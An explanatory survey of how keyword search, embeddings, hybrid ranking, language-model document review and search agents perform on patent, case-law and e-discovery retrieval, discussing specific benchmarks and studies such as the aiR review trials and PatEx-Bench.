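An embedding summarises a whole chunk in one list of numbers, so a three-word detail in a long passage barely changes it. *Your Embedding Model is SMARTer Than You Think* (2026), which deals with searches over text and images, notes that a high similarity score can reflect general relatedness without reflecting such details at all. Descriptions of a trap "with a lid" and a trap "without a lid" share their subject and nearly all their words, so their embeddings will usually be close together, even though infringement may depend on the lid.

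Zhang and colleagues point out that matching the theme is often enough to find the right patent in a small test collection, but among millions of patents, thousands share the theme. They stored a separate vector for each claim. To compare two patents, the software finds the most similar claim in the other patent for each claim in the first, then adds up these similarities (an operation called MaxSim). Combined with some context from the first claim, this raised recall at 100 from 42% to 45% for documents matching the main claim, and from 22% to 31% for documents matching the dependent claims, which narrow the main claim by adding details.

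Clearance searches pose a further difficulty because the query usually describes a product, while the relevant documents contain broad claims. Product features that a claim doesn't mention make no difference to infringement, but they lower the cosine similarity, which measures how much the two texts have in common relative to everything in both.

Suppose an embedding had one number for each technical feature, 1 if the feature was present and 0 if not. A product has 25 features. A broad claim lists four of them and nothing else, so it covers the product. The two have four features in common, and their vectors have lengths √4 and √25, so their cosine similarity is 4/(2 × 5), or 0.4. A narrow claim lists 25 features, 24 of which the product has. It doesn't cover the product, because the product lacks one of the features, but its similarity is 24/25, or 0.96. A search would rank the patent that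 doesn't cover the product far above the one that does. Describing the product in more detail would lower the broad claim's similarity further, even though the claim would still cover the product.

Real embeddings don't store features so neatly, and nobody seems to have measured directly how often this happens in clearance work. The weak results on X and A documents are indirect evidence. An obvious remedy is to search for each feature separately, in general words, and check which patents claim only things the product has. Blume and colleagues tried something similar, comparing each element of a claim with each paragraph of a document and combining the scores. This method told X documents from A documents correctly 60% of the time, slightly less often than comparing whole claims with chunks. They suspected that the weighting caused this, and that a model trained to compare elements with paragraphs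 would do better.

### A comparison of 22 models

*Benchmarking Patent Embeddings* (Yousefiramandi and Cooney, 2026) is the broadest test of embeddings on patents so far. Yousefiramandi and Cooney work for Clarivate, which sells patent data and search tools. They count 22 embedding models, but their list has 21 plus BM25. The collection holds 113,148 patents on assistive technology, such as wheelchairs and hearing aids, all in English or English translation. Each of 46,069 patents served as a query, and the software had to find the other patents in the collection linked to it by citation, which is an imperfect stand-in for relevance. Half the queries had only one such patent, and the average was 2.8.

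The main score, nDCG@10, runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when relevant documents appear nearer the top of the first ten results. The best model, Nvidia's Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B, scored 0.197 using title, abstract and claims. On average, its top ten results contained 24% of the cited patents, compared with 17% for BM25. Its top 100 contained an average of 51%, compared with 35% for BM25, so someone who read all 100 results for every query would still miss about half of the cited patents.

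The table gives scores for some of the models, averaged over six ways of choosing the text.

| Model | Parameters | All queries | Cited patent in same class | Cited patent in another class | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-Embed-Nemotron-8B | 8 billion | 0.187 | 0.188 | 0.082 | 56% |
| Qwen3-8B | 8 billion | 0.181 | 0.183 | 0.075 | 59% |
| KaLM-Gemma3-12B | 12 billion | 0.171 | 0.173 | 0.071 | 59% |
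| patembed-base | 344 million | 0.163 | 0.165 | 0.070 | 57% |
| BM25 | none | 0.144 | 0.146 | 0.055 | 63% |
| AnswerAI-ColBERT | 33 million | 0.131 | 0.133 | 0.048 | 64% |

Larger models performed better within the same family, but the largest model, with 12 billion parameters, did not perform best overall. Patembed-base, trained on patents, performed about as well as general models several times its size. BM25 outperformed several embedding models, including PatentSBERTa, which was also trained on patents.

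The scores fell by roughly 55 to 65% when the cited patent was in another technical class, for example when a patent on mobility aids cited one on vision aids. Part of this drop may come from the scoring, because more than half of the queries in the cross-class group also had relevant patents in their own class, which presumably took some of the top places. But the drop is large and appears in every model. In a clearance search, these misses matter most, because a door-hinge maker's patent on a spring can block the sale of a mousetrap.

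Yousefiramandi and Cooney further trained four models on the assistive-technology patents, each with two different sets of examples, and tested the eight resulting models on DAPFAM, a separate collection covering many technologies. Five of the eight did worse there than before the training, and the biggest loss was 9.5%. Scores on DAPFAM were about 90% lower for cross-class citations than for same-class ones, even for models without the extra training. A company that tunes its search tool on its own field may therefore improve searches within that field but make the tool worse at finding relevant patents from outside it.

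### Merging the rankings

Word matching and embeddings miss different documents, so many products run both. Their scores aren't comparable, since a BM25 score has no fixed maximum and a cosine can't exceed 1. Reciprocal rank fusion avoids the problem by using only each document's position in the two lists:

fused score = 1/(60 + keyword rank) + 1/(60 + vector rank)

The constant 60 is customary. A document missing from one list gets nothing for it. Take three documents:

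| Document | Keyword rank | Vector rank | Fused score | Final place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 100 | 1/61 + 1/160 = 0.0226 | 2 |
| B | 10 | 12 | 1/70 + 1/72 = 0.0282 | 1 |
| C | not found | 1 | 0 + 1/61 = 0.0164 | 3 |

Document B wins even though neither method put it near the top. Document C comes last despite ranking first in vector search, and any document that both methods rank 61st or better will beat it. Favouring documents that both methods find is sensible when the user wants a few good results. But an oddly worded patent that only vector search can find is in the same position as document C, and a user who reads 50 fused results may never reach it.

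In the Japanese study, Zhang and colleagues found that fusing BM25 and vector search results failed to lift some relevant documents from the candidate pool into the top 100. For the main claim, recall at 100 was 18% with BM25, 41.8% with vector search and 42.0% with the two fused, while the pool of top-200 candidates that went into the fusion contained 44.7% of the relevant documents. For the dependent claims, recall after fusion was 36.9%, although the pool contained 42.0%.

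The main alternative to reciprocal rank fusion is a weighted average of the keyword and embedding scores. The software rescales both sets of scores to run from 0 to 1, then gives, for example, 70% of the weight to the embeddings. On the assistive-technology patents, Yousefiramandi and Cooney found that a well-chosen weight improved all five models they tried by 0.002 to 0.015. The strongest model gained least, and reciprocal rank fusion made it slightly worse.

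Neither method closed the gap between technical classes. For the best model, the difference between same-class and cross-class scores was 0.106 both before and after averaging with BM25. A patent from another field tends to use different words and describe a different purpose, so keyword and vector search both rank it low. A product advertised as "hybrid search" may therefore not cover this case.

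### The limit of a single vector

Better training might reduce the losses described so far, but Weller and colleagues, at Google DeepMind and Johns Hopkins University, proved that one kind of loss would remain. If a system represents each document and each query as a single vector with a fixed number of dimensions (the count of numbers in the vector), a large enough collection will contain combinations of documents that no query can return.

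The proof assumes that each of n documents has a unit-length vector of d numbers, and that a user might want any group of k documents. For each group, some query vector must score every document in the group at least 2γ higher than every document outside it, where γ sets how much room the system has for noise.

Consider two different groups, S and T. S contains some document i that T lacks, and T contains some document j that S lacks. The query vector for S has to score i above j by 2γ, while the query vector for T has to score j above i by 2γ. Two vectors that disagree this much must lie at least 2γ apart. Each query vector can therefore have a ball of radius γ around it that overlaps no other, and all the balls fit inside one larger ball of radius 1 + γ. Volume grows as the radius to the power d, so the larger ball has room for at most ((1 + γ)/γ)^d small ones. The number of possible groups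 can't be greater than that:

C(n, k) ≤ (1 + 1/γ)^d

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k documents from n. With γ at 0.1, which Weller and colleagues consider roughly normal for current models, a collection of 10 million documents needs vectors of at least 61 numbers to be able to return any group of 10 documents, at least 521 for any group of 100, and at least 4,257 for any group of 1,000. The largest embeddings in research have about 4,096 numbers.

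Those are minimums, and vectors need more numbers in practice. The researchers also had a computer adjust the vectors directly to fit all the correct answers, with no language involved. The vectors needed more than 18 numbers each to return every pair from 100 documents, while the formula gives a minimum of 4.

The LIMIT test uses very easy questions. It has 50,000 short texts, each saying what some person likes, and 1,000 queries of the form "who likes X?". Each query is answered by two texts, drawn from the same set of 46 in nearly every possible pairing. The best embedding models struggled to get 20% of the answers into their top 100, while BM25 was close to perfect because the words matched. Even when the search was limited to those 46 texts, no embedding model got all the answers into its top 20. Gemini 2.5 Pro, a language model given all 46 texts and the questions together, answered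 every question correctly.

Later researchers accept the proof but doubt that it explains these failures. In *Is Dimensionality a Barrier for Retrieval Models?*, Bangachev, Bresler and colleagues (2026) showed that, for groups of k documents out of n, the number of dimensions needed for the largest possible gap grows only in proportion to k × log(n/k). For groups of ten, going from a million documents to a billion requires only about 60% more dimensions. If a gap of any size is enough, 2k + 1 dimensions will do, or 21 for groups of ten. But the gap this guarantees is far smaller than a computer's rounding errors, so no working search engine could rely on it.

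To find what limits recall, Wikum, Mishra and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Query Encoders Can Be Hard*, took document vectors from real models on 20 collections and used the right answers to calculate the best possible vector for each query. These ideal vectors achieved recall above 95% on nearly all the collections, while the vectors the models produced from the query text rarely got above 50% and often stayed below 25%. A model with 4 billion parameters, trained on LIMIT queries, answered all its training queries correctly but had a recall of only 7% on new ones, although the answers came from the same 46 texts.

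So there is usually a query vector that would retrieve the right documents, but the model produces a different one. This is more encouraging for searchers than the original proof, because rewording a query produces a new vector that may retrieve them. It is less clear whether training can fix the problem. Wikum and colleagues constructed a task in which a small network could map every query to a correct vector, but any training method that uses only averages over the examples would need exponentially many steps to find that network. They acknowledge that the task is contrived.

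One way around the limit is to store many vectors per document, often one for each token, and combine them with MaxSim. Garg and Shiragur (2026), in *Retrieval Needs Multivectors*, proved that for some sets of queries and documents, single vectors must be exponentially large to rank everything correctly, while a moderate number of small vectors is enough. After training, a multi-vector model recalled 99.8% of the answers to new LIMIT queries. On patents, however, the three multi-vector models in the comparison of 22, including AnswerAI-ColBERT in the table, scored below most single-vector models. They were also small, so the comparison doesn't settle which design is better for patents.

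### Court decisions and statutes

Tests on case law have mostly used passages that one court cites from another. *UK-PRBENCH* (Premasiri and Ranasinghe, September 2026) draws on 64,284 British judgments. Each query is a paragraph that cites an earlier decision, with the citation blanked out, and the software has to find the cited paragraph among 8,739 candidates, far fewer than a real case-law database would contain. The best model without training on the task, an embedding model for legal text, ranked the right paragraph first for 40% of queries and left it out of the top 50 for 19%. After training on the task, the best set-up ranked the right paragraph first about half the time.

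Lawyers seldom start a search with a finished paragraph, so *CanLegalRAGBench* (Zhao, Taranukhin and colleagues, 2026) uses 532 questions that a language model wrote from Canadian decisions, in the style of lawyers and members of the public. Law students and a paralegal supplied the answers and the cases that support them. BM25 found 19% of those cases in its top ten results and 31% in its top 25. The best system, which used a Google embedding model and added a draft answer to each query, found 46% and 63%. Experts who checked the results for 30 questions found that some cases scored as wrong were relevant.

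Word matching did better than vector search on a collection of Chinese cases, where *When Rules Learn* (2026) reports an average recall of 59% for BM25, ahead of a general embedding model and two trained on legal text. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) found the opposite on questions about Korean statutes, and reciprocal rank fusion slightly lowered recall. The wording of the queries most likely explains the difference. The Chinese queries describe cases in much the same language as the decisions, while the Korean queries are questions whose words differ a good deal from those of the statutes. Word matching may therefore work better for a lawyer who pastes in a passage from a brief than for a client who types a question.

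Average recall also overstates how well a tool works for a user who needs every relevant document. In *Mining Legal Arguments in U.S. Corporate Case Law* (2026), BM25 searched a filtered pool of passages from the same case and put 51% of the relevant ones in its top 20. The top 20 included all the relevant passages for only 32% of the queries. The best embedding model, trained for the task, reached 57% and 36% on the same two measures.

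### Material that text search does not reach

The methods above rely on the important information being in the text. A drawing in a mechanical patent may show a feature that the description never mentions, and a drawing counts as prior art for what it shows. Design patents, which protect how a product looks, consist almost entirely of drawings. In 2026 the US patent office asked suppliers for software that takes an image as the query. According to FedScoop's *USPTO seeking AI-driven image search tool for patent examiners*, the office called relying on text and classification alone "no longer sufficient", particularly for highly visual applications. Aaron Capron, a patent lawyer and former examiner, told FedScoop that some language models have trouble with patent figures, which people draft in very different ways.

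Logos raise the same problem in trademark searches. A picture of a leaping cat has no spelling to compare, so trademark offices give each logo codes for what it depicts. A search then depends on two people describing a shape in the same way. Image comparison helps, but it can miss logos that share an idea and look quite different in detail, which buyers can still confuse.

A chemical compound can have a systematic name, several trade names and a registry number, but a patent that covers it may give none of them. Chemical claims often show a drawing of a core structure with variable positions and list the groups that can go in each. Ten options at each of six positions cover a million compounds, and the text needn't name the one a company wants to sell. If it doesn't, a text search for the name will miss the patent, and an embedding of the surrounding text will show at best that the patent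 concerns similar drugs. Finding such a claim takes software that compares structures atom by atom.

Prior art also includes material outside the patent system, such as journal articles, theses, product manuals, conference posters, videos and the products themselves. Much of this material is behind paywalls, exists only on paper or has disappeared from the web. A validity search may depend on a brochure from a trade fair, and no ranking method can find it if the database doesn't contain it.

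## Language models that read and sort documents one by one

A ranking only determines which documents a person or a language model will read. That reader then has to decide whether each document is relevant, and can reject a relevant one that the search had found. Lawyers use language models for this step in document review, and patent researchers are testing them on comparing claims with earlier documents.

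### From lawyers' labels to written instructions

Lawyers have used software to help with document review since about 2010, a practice called technology-assisted review. In its earliest form, senior lawyers spent days labelling a training set of documents as responsive or not. A program learned which words tended to appear in the responsive documents and used them to score the rest. Training then stopped, so the program learned nothing about any issue missing from the training set.

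Continuous active learning eliminated the fixed training set. The software puts its highest-scoring documents first in the queue, lawyers label them, and the software retrains on the new labels. The review ends when very few responsive documents turn up. Cormack and Grossman (2026), in *Comparing GenAI to Machine Learning and Manual Review for eDiscovery*, point out that technology-assisted review worked well in a 2009 test on 569,034 emails. Precision ranged from 67% (with 87% recall) to 88% (with 69% recall), although at most 1.5% of the emails were relevant to any one request.

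Both methods depend on the lawyers' labels. A reviewer who wrongly rejects a document loses it and also teaches the software to reject others like it, as the legal technology analyst Cameron notes in *Gen AI TAR* (2026). A language model can start without labels because it follows written instructions. The drawback, according to JD Supra's *AI rEvolution* (2024), is that lawyers who disagree with the model's answers can't retrain it with their own decisions and have to change the question instead.

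### One document through a review

Suppose a customer sues a mousetrap maker over a broken finger and asks for every document showing that the company knew the trap's spring was dangerous. The company's files include an email from an engineer: "Two more Kestrels back, same as Leeds." Kestrel was the company's internal name for the trap, and the first accident happened in Leeds.

The company's lawyers first write down what makes a document responsive. In aiR, a review tool from the US company Relativity, they fill in a form with an overview of the case, the people and organisations involved, special terms and the criteria. The software sends this prompt and the text of the email to a language model. The model returns a label on a scale from "junk" to "highly relevant", with "borderline" in the middle, along with a written reason and quotations from the document.

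If the prompt doesn't explain Kestrel and Leeds, the model will probably label the email not relevant, on the grounds that the email discusses returned goods but no injury. Relativity recommends trying the prompt on 50 documents, some relevant and some not, and comparing the labels with those of human reviewers. If the email is among the 50, a lawyer can spot the disagreement, add the two names to the prompt and run it again. Once the labels match well enough, the lawyers check the prompt on a larger sample and then run it on the remaining documents. Afterwards they may also check a sample of the documents labeled not relevant.

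A test on 50 documents can easily miss a gap in the relevance criteria. Suppose 25 of the 50 are relevant, and the lawyers forgot to include an issue that accounts for 2% of all relevant documents. The chance that none of the 25 concerns that issue is 0.98²⁵, or about 60%. The model can then match the human labels on all 50 documents even though its prompt omits the issue.

### The 1,600-document study

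Keeling, Mangum and colleagues (2026) tested aiR on documents from a closed matter in which a company had answered a regulator's subpoena. Their article, *Prompting Change with GenAI in Large-Scale Document Review*, appeared in a University of Florida law journal. They work at Redgrave LLP, a US law firm that uses such tools for its clients, and ran the study with a vendor.

The team sampled 1,600 documents, mostly emails and attachments, that lawyers had labelled during the original matter. They excluded about 6% of the collection because the files had little or no text, or more than 150 kilobytes of it. They tested the prompt on two sets of 50 documents and revised it after each, mainly because the tool was marking documents as responsive just for containing certain industry terms.

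Two lawyers who had led the original review set the reference labels. They divided the 1,600 documents between them, so only one person judged each, and the article doesn't report how often the two would have agreed. They had also settled disagreements in the test rounds, so the prompt already reflected their views to some extent.

| Label from aiR | Documents | Responsive according to the two lawyers |
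|---|---|---|
| Relevant | 554 | 469 |
| Borderline | 368 | 69 |
| Not relevant | 600 | 10 |
| Junk | 62 | 2 |
| Error, no label | 16 | 9 |
| Total | 1,600 | 559 |

With only documents labeled "relevant" counted as responsive, recall was 83.9% (469/559) and precision was 84.7% (469/554). (A prepublication version gave recall as 89%, and the final article doesn't explain the change.) Counting borderline documents as responsive too raises recall to 96.2% but lowers precision to 58.4%. *Beyond the Bar* (2024), an earlier study with vendor and law-firm authors, reported almost the same results, with 96% recall and 60% precision.

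Only 12 of the 90 missed documents had a clear negative label. The other 78 were borderline or had produced an error. If lawyers read all 384 borderline and error documents and judged them correctly, recall would reach 98%. In this study, recall depended mostly on what the firm did with uncertain cases. Keeling and colleagues also write that aiR found responsive documents about as well as the original reviewers, with fewer false alarms, but they give no recall or precision for those reviewers.

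The tool's results varied much more when it had to sort documents by issue. For an issue limited to 2023, it found all 17 relevant documents but also flagged 76 others, largely because it couldn't see the documents' dates. For another issue, where the evidence was mostly in spreadsheets and charts, it tagged only 13 of the 57 documents that reviewers had tagged. For a third, the article's counts give 89% recall and 64% precision, although its table has the two figures roughly reversed.

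The tool did worst on the company's workpapers, a type of document specific to its industry. The team had set aside 200 of them for a separate test but gave up after trying a smaller sample. The export system had put each workpaper's explanatory cover page in a separate file, so the tool read the two separately. The tool also couldn't follow links to supporting documents or tell a blank template from a completed one, and the extracted text didn't show which boxes were ticked.

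### A larger comparison and a reanalysis

In June 2026 Redgrave published a second study, on 45,004 public documents from the opioid maker Mallinckrodt. A document was responsive only if it showed that the company had complied with, broken or recklessly disregarded federal rules on drug marketing and controlled substances. According to Redgrave, the aiR review took 18 hours of lawyers' time, compared with 1,123 hours for a team of 24 people using active learning.

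An expert judged a random sample of 1,000 documents without seeing either set of results and found 73 responsive. The aiR tool had found 64 of these (88% recall), and the team had found 47 (64% recall). The sample contained few responsive documents, so the 95% confidence intervals for recall are wide, at 78 to 94% for aiR and 52 to 75% for the team. Precision was 29% for aiR and 39% for the team.

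Cormack and Grossman, who developed continuous active learning, obtained the data and argue that the two recall figures aren't comparable. The team's figure counts a document only if the software put it forward and a junior reviewer then marked it responsive. The figure for aiR counts everything the tool flagged, including marginal documents and errors, with no human check. The junior reviewers had rejected 34% of the documents that the expert considered responsive, so no software could have achieved much higher recall with those reviewers making the final decision.

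Cormack and Grossman calculate recall of 64% for active learning and 59.5% for aiR when the junior reviewers' decisions apply to both methods. With no human check on either, recall is 97% for active learning and 88% for aiR. The active learning software apparently reached 97% by putting forward 34,409 of the 45,004 documents, so using it this way isn't a practical alternative.

Cormack and Grossman's better evidence comes from a program that learned from only 2,000 of the junior reviewers' labels. It roughly matched aiR and ran in eight seconds once the documents were in numerical form. At the team's pace, labelling 2,000 documents would take 50 to 65 hours, compared with 18 hours for the aiR review. The language model's advantage in this case was therefore perhaps 40 fewer hours of human work. Relativity declined to tell Cormack and Grossman the price per document.

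The expert's labels were uncertain too. Redgrave later showed the expert the tool's reasons for flagging 151 documents that he had rejected. He relabeled ten of the documents as responsive, so he had missed at least 10 of 83 responsive documents. Cameron objects that nobody established whether the reasons were correct or merely persuasive. Nobody rechecked the documents that both the expert and aiR had rejected, so these figures leave out any responsive documents that both missed.

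Such disagreement between reviewers is normal. Cormack and Grossman measure agreement by dividing the number of documents that both reviewers call responsive by the number that at least one of them calls responsive. In earlier studies, this overlap was 16% to 35% for different professional reviewers, and 60% to 81% for one expert judging the same documents at different times. Recall of 88% therefore means that the tool found 88% of the documents that one person would have called responsive.

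The low precision has a simpler explanation, since only 7.3% of the Mallinckrodt documents were responsive, compared with 35% of the 1,600-document sample. In that sample, aiR labelled 37% of the non-responsive documents relevant or borderline. With the same error rates, its precision would fall from 58% to about 17% in a collection with Mallinckrodt's share of responsive documents, so the 29% it achieved there was rather good. But the technology-assisted reviews of 2009 had much higher precision, even though an even smaller share of their documents was relevant.

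### Errors that a clearer prompt can repair

The errors that are easiest to fix come from missing or vague instructions. Relativity's examples are undefined acronyms, people and code words, and ambiguous wording. The error with the Kestrel email was of this kind, as was the first study's trouble with industry terms. But lawyers can define only the names they know about, and the STAIRS study showed that one device can have more names than anyone manages to trace. A language model can sometimes guess from context what an unfamiliar name refers to, but a seven-word email provides little context.

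A clearer prompt can't supply information that the model doesn't receive. Suppose the mousetrap engineer writes "See attached, we should talk" and attaches a table of returns by month. Each file means little without the other, and a tool that reads them separately may reject both. To fix this, Keeling and colleagues suggest merging cover pages with the documents they describe and filtering by date before the model reads anything.

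Very long files may get no label. Relativity accepts up to 300 kilobytes of text per document but warns that many files above 150 kilobytes, or very roughly 25,000 words, will produce errors and no result. It now offers a separate analysis for image files. Lawyers have to send files the tool can't process to human reviewers. In one review described by Conventus Law, lawyers set aside 4,932 files for other inspection and ran the tool on 197,010.

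Leaving those files unread can lower recall. In the 1,600-document study, nine of the 16 documents that produced errors were responsive. If the 6% of documents that the team excluded at the start were responsive at the same rate as the rest, and nobody read them, recall over the whole collection would drop from 84% to 79%.

### Labels that change between runs

The same model with the same prompt can label the same document differently on a second run. The clearest figures come from literature screening of the kind done in medicine, where researchers decide which publications belong in a review. In *Evaluating human and LLM screening workflows in a conceptually complex scoping review* (2026), two runs of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 with the same prompt disagreed on 94 of 1,131 records. Each run found about 83% of the 316 eligible records, so the disagreement didn't show in their overall scores. But 14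 eligible records appeared only in the first run's results and 15 only in the second's.

Keeping every record that either run selected would have raised recall to 87% and increased the number of records to read from about 500 to 548. Recall would have reached 97% if the two runs had missed records independently, but both missed the same 40 eligible records. Repeating a run recovers documents that the model missed by chance, but few of those it consistently misjudges.

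Some of the variation is deliberate. A setting called temperature controls how much randomness the software uses when it chooses each word, and at zero it should always choose the most likely word. *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers. Lowering the temperature from one to zero cut the rate of changed verdicts from 13.3% to 2.8% for one model, but only from 13.9% to 7.9% for another.

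Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, asked three models 500 questions based on appeals that had divided the judges, repeating each question 20 times with the temperature at zero. Claude 3.5 gave inconsistent answers about who should win on 10.6% of the questions, GPT-4o on 43% and Gemini 1.5 on 50.4%. These are old models and the questions were deliberately hard, so the rates don't apply to ordinary document review today. A legal expert who compared pairs of contradictory answers found that they weighed the same arguments differently but contained no unsound analysis.

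Blair-Stanek and Van Durme suggest that the remaining variation comes from the way computers round numbers. Adding the same numbers in a different order can give a slightly different total, and the order can depend on which server handles the request and how busy it is. When two words are almost equally likely, that difference can change which one the model writes, which then affects the rest of the answer. The documents most at risk of inconsistent sorting are therefore those the model is almost equally likely to label relevant or irrelevant.

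If a model could identify its own doubtful labels, a person could check them. Baratov, van Stein and Verberne (2026) tested this in *Breaking Bureaucracy* with ten open models that an organisation can run on its own computers. Each model read 123 contracts and decided whether each of 17 statements agreed with the contract, contradicted it or had no basis in it. The best model was right 81.2% of the time, compared with 86.9% for a smaller model trained on labelled contracts. The probabilities that most of the models assigned to their own labels didn't reliably separate right labels from wrong ones.

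A firm can run the prompt twice and have a lawyer review every document that gets two different labels. National Law Review recommends comparing repeated runs and splitting a long request into several short ones. Both methods cost more, and neither fully removes the inconsistency. A party that used a language model should also keep the original labels and reasons, because a new run may not reproduce them, unlike a repeated Boolean query.

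### Comparing a patent claim with a document

In patent work, the criteria are the features listed in the claim. To decide whether an old patent defeats a claim to a mousetrap with a base, spring, bait cup and lid, a model has to find all four parts there. If it overlooks the lid, it will call the claim new and discard a patent that defeats it. If a claim had six features and the model had an independent 95% chance of recognising each one, it would recognise a fully matching document only 74% of the time (0.95⁶).

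*Is It Novel and Why?* (Knappich, Hätty and colleagues, 2026) introduces FiNE-Patents, a dataset for testing this comparison feature by feature. It contains 3,658 claims from European applications in computing and related fields, which average about six features each. Half are original claims that an examiner rejected because a single earlier patent disclosed everything in them. The other half are claims that the office later granted, usually after the applicant added something. For the rejected claims, the examiner identified in a written opinion which passages of the earlier patent disclose which feature.

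A model received a claim and an earlier patent. It had to find the passages that disclosed each feature of the claim, identify any new features, and decide whether the claim as a whole was new. The earlier patents averaged nearly 12,000 words. The largest model, Qwen3.5 with 397 billion parameters, found 39% of the passages that examiners had cited for each feature, while an embedding model found 23%. Examiners had cited only 15 to 17% of the passages Qwen3.5 chose, but this understates its precision because examiners don't have to cite every passage that discloses a feature.

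Knappich and colleagues compared having the model do everything in a single step with having it examine each feature separately and then combine the results. Examining features separately made the largest model better at identifying new ones, raising its combined score for precision and recall from 45 to 60 out of 100. But its accuracy on the whole claim fell from 69% to 63%, compared with 50% for guessing.

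Accuracy counts both kinds of error equally, though a searcher cares more about a missed document. Both error rates can be calculated from the accuracy and the share of claims that a model called new.

| Model and method | Accuracy | Defeating documents missed | New claims wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, single step | 69% | 32% | 30% |
| Qwen3.5, 397 billion, feature by feature | 63% | 17% | 57% |
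| Qwen3, 30 billion, single step | 61% | 58% | 19% |
| Qwen3, 30 billion, feature by feature | 58% | 80% | 3% |

Examining features separately nearly halved the larger model's misses, even though accuracy fell. A searcher who plans to read everything the model flags might well prefer this method. The same change made the smaller model miss four in five of the documents that defeat a claim, so a method that works with one model needs retesting before anyone uses it with another.

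The most accurate program in the study was a small BERT model, trained on labelled claims, that was right 75% of the time. It read only the claim and not the earlier patents. Nobody can judge novelty without those patents, so the model must have learned to recognise the style of a granted claim. Applicants tend to narrow their claims before grant, which makes them longer and adds words such as "wherein" and "characterized". Knappich and colleagues had already balanced the claims by length and deleted the reference numbers that applicants often add, but other clues remained, including punctuation and technical field.

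To test whether the language models used the same clues, the researchers collected 278 claims that BERT had misjudged. Working in a single step, the largest model was 65% accurate on these claims, down only slightly from 69%, and some of the other set-ups did better than before. None of these models had been trained on the labelled claims, so they had no chance to learn the shortcut. A vendor that reports high accuracy for a trained novelty classifier should therefore also report its accuracy when it isn't given the earlier document.

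Finding the right passage doesn't seem to be the main obstacle to judging novelty. The smaller Qwen model's accuracy stayed at about 62% when it was given the passages the examiner cited. *PANORAMA* (Lim, Nam and colleagues, 2025) found a similar gap in 8,143 US examination records. Its test has three steps: picking out which of eight candidate documents an examiner cited, choosing the key paragraph from five, and deciding whether the claim is new, lacks novelty or is obvious.

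The best scores were 77 for choosing documents, where guessing gives 6, and 63 for picking the paragraph, where guessing gives 27. For the final decision, the models received the paragraphs that the examiner had relied on, but the best score was 45, where guessing gives 32. Several models gave nearly the same answer every time. The tests used models from 2024 and early 2025, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current ones may do better. *PatRe* (2026), which had models write examiners' letters and applicants' replies, also found that the models imitated the form well but struggled to analyse the prior art precisely.

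Three small models scored between 15 and 29 on the final decision before training on the US records, and between 48 and 52 afterward. But when Knappich and colleagues trained a simple program on the same task using only the claims, it scored 41, higher than most of the language models that had not been trained on the records. Much of the improvement may therefore come from learning what rejected claims look like, which doesn't help a model decide whether a particular document discloses the lid.

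## Search agents that write their own queries

A search agent is a language model that both runs the search and reads the results, using what it finds in each round to write the next query.

Professional searchers follow a similar loop. They run a query, check how many documents it returns, broaden it to find other aspects of the invention, and narrow it until the list is short enough to read. *Teaching Language Models to Narrow Boolean Patent Searches from Search Feedback* (2026) draws on 38,397 search reports from the Japan Patent Office containing 425,405 lines of Boolean queries, about 11 per report.

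### One search, step by step

Suppose an agent has to check whether the mousetrap with a base, spring, bait cup and lid is new. It reads the application and splits the claim into concepts to search for separately, such as a spring-driven trap and a covered bait holder. It sends a first query to a search tool, which returns a list of titles and abstracts. The agent opens the two patents that look closest. One describes a trap with a base, spring and cup but no lid, and its term for the cup is "lure receptacle".

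The agent now searches for a lure receptacle with a cover or closure. The search returns an older patent on a rat trap with a hinged cover over the lure. The agent opens that patent, finds all four parts, and writes a report rejecting the claim.

The second query depended on a term the agent learned in the first round. An agent can follow such a trail of names much faster than Blair and Maron could by hand.

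The agent can also miss a relevant document at several points. It may never write a query that returns the document, which is likely with the door-hinge maker's spring patent. If the document does appear in the results, the agent may not open it, because the results show only the title and abstract, and the feature that matters may be deep in the description.

An agent can also open a relevant document and then leave it out of the report. It may overlook the relevant detail when reading, or it may no longer have the full text when it writes, because a long search can exceed the amount of text the model can process at once. The software then usually replaces the older part with a summary.

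Finally, the agent may stop too early. In a novelty search it can reasonably stop at the first document that discloses every element of the invention, but in a clearance search it has to keep looking. Three queries in a row with no new results may mean that nothing is left to find, or that all three were versions of the same idea.

### The PatEx-Bench test

In *Novel or Not?*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured where agents lose documents. Their test, PatEx-Bench, uses 1,000 US patent applications as originally filed. For each application, the agent searched a collection of 1,011,901 patents and 52,105 scientific papers, restricted to documents published before the filing date.

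The agent could use Boolean search, BM25 and vector search. The results contained only titles, abstracts and bibliographic details, so the agent had to open a document to see more, such as its claims. Within 50 steps, it had to submit an office action, an examiner's letter giving a decision on the claims and the reasons for it. The answer key was the 2,946 patents and 178 papers that the real examiners had cited, about three per application.

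The researchers measured recall at three stages: the share of these references that appeared in the agent's search results, that it opened, and that it used in the office action. The table covers six of the 13 agents and includes the share of cases in which each agreed with the examiner's decision.

| Model running the agent | In the results | Opened | Used | Same decision as examiner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
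| Claude Opus 5 | 48.7% | 35.6% | 32.4% | 87.0% |
| Qwen3.8-Max | 41.4% | 30.1% | 29.1% | 85.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 44.1% | 26.8% | 24.7% | 79.9% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 35.5% | 21.8% | 19.5% | 87.6% |
| PatEx-Agent | 38.7% | 23.2% | 18.2% | 82.9% |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23.2% | 12.1% | 12.0% | 69.7% |

Claude Opus 5 was the best agent at all three stages. Out of every 100 references the examiners had cited, its queries did not retrieve 51, it left another 13 unopened in the results, and it opened 3 that it did not use. About three-quarters of the references it missed therefore never appeared in its search results, so it had no chance to judge them.

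Other agents lost more references at the second stage. DeepSeek's results contained more of the references than Qwen3.8-Max's, but DeepSeek left 17 in every 100 unopened and ended up using fewer. The pattern was stronger for scientific papers. PatEx-Agent, a small model that the researchers trained for the task, had 69% of the cited papers in its results, opened 38% and used 28%. The collection had about twenty times as many patents as papers, which probably made the papers easier to retrieve.

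Wang and colleagues describe two searches on patent applications in artificial intelligence. In one, the agent split the claim into complementary concepts, reworded its queries for the different tools, checked the candidates, and gave each reference its own role in the rejection. In the other, the examiner's reference appeared in the results, but the agent never opened or used it. The legal grounds in the second office action were correct but incomplete. Someone who read only that office action could not have told that the search had found a better document.

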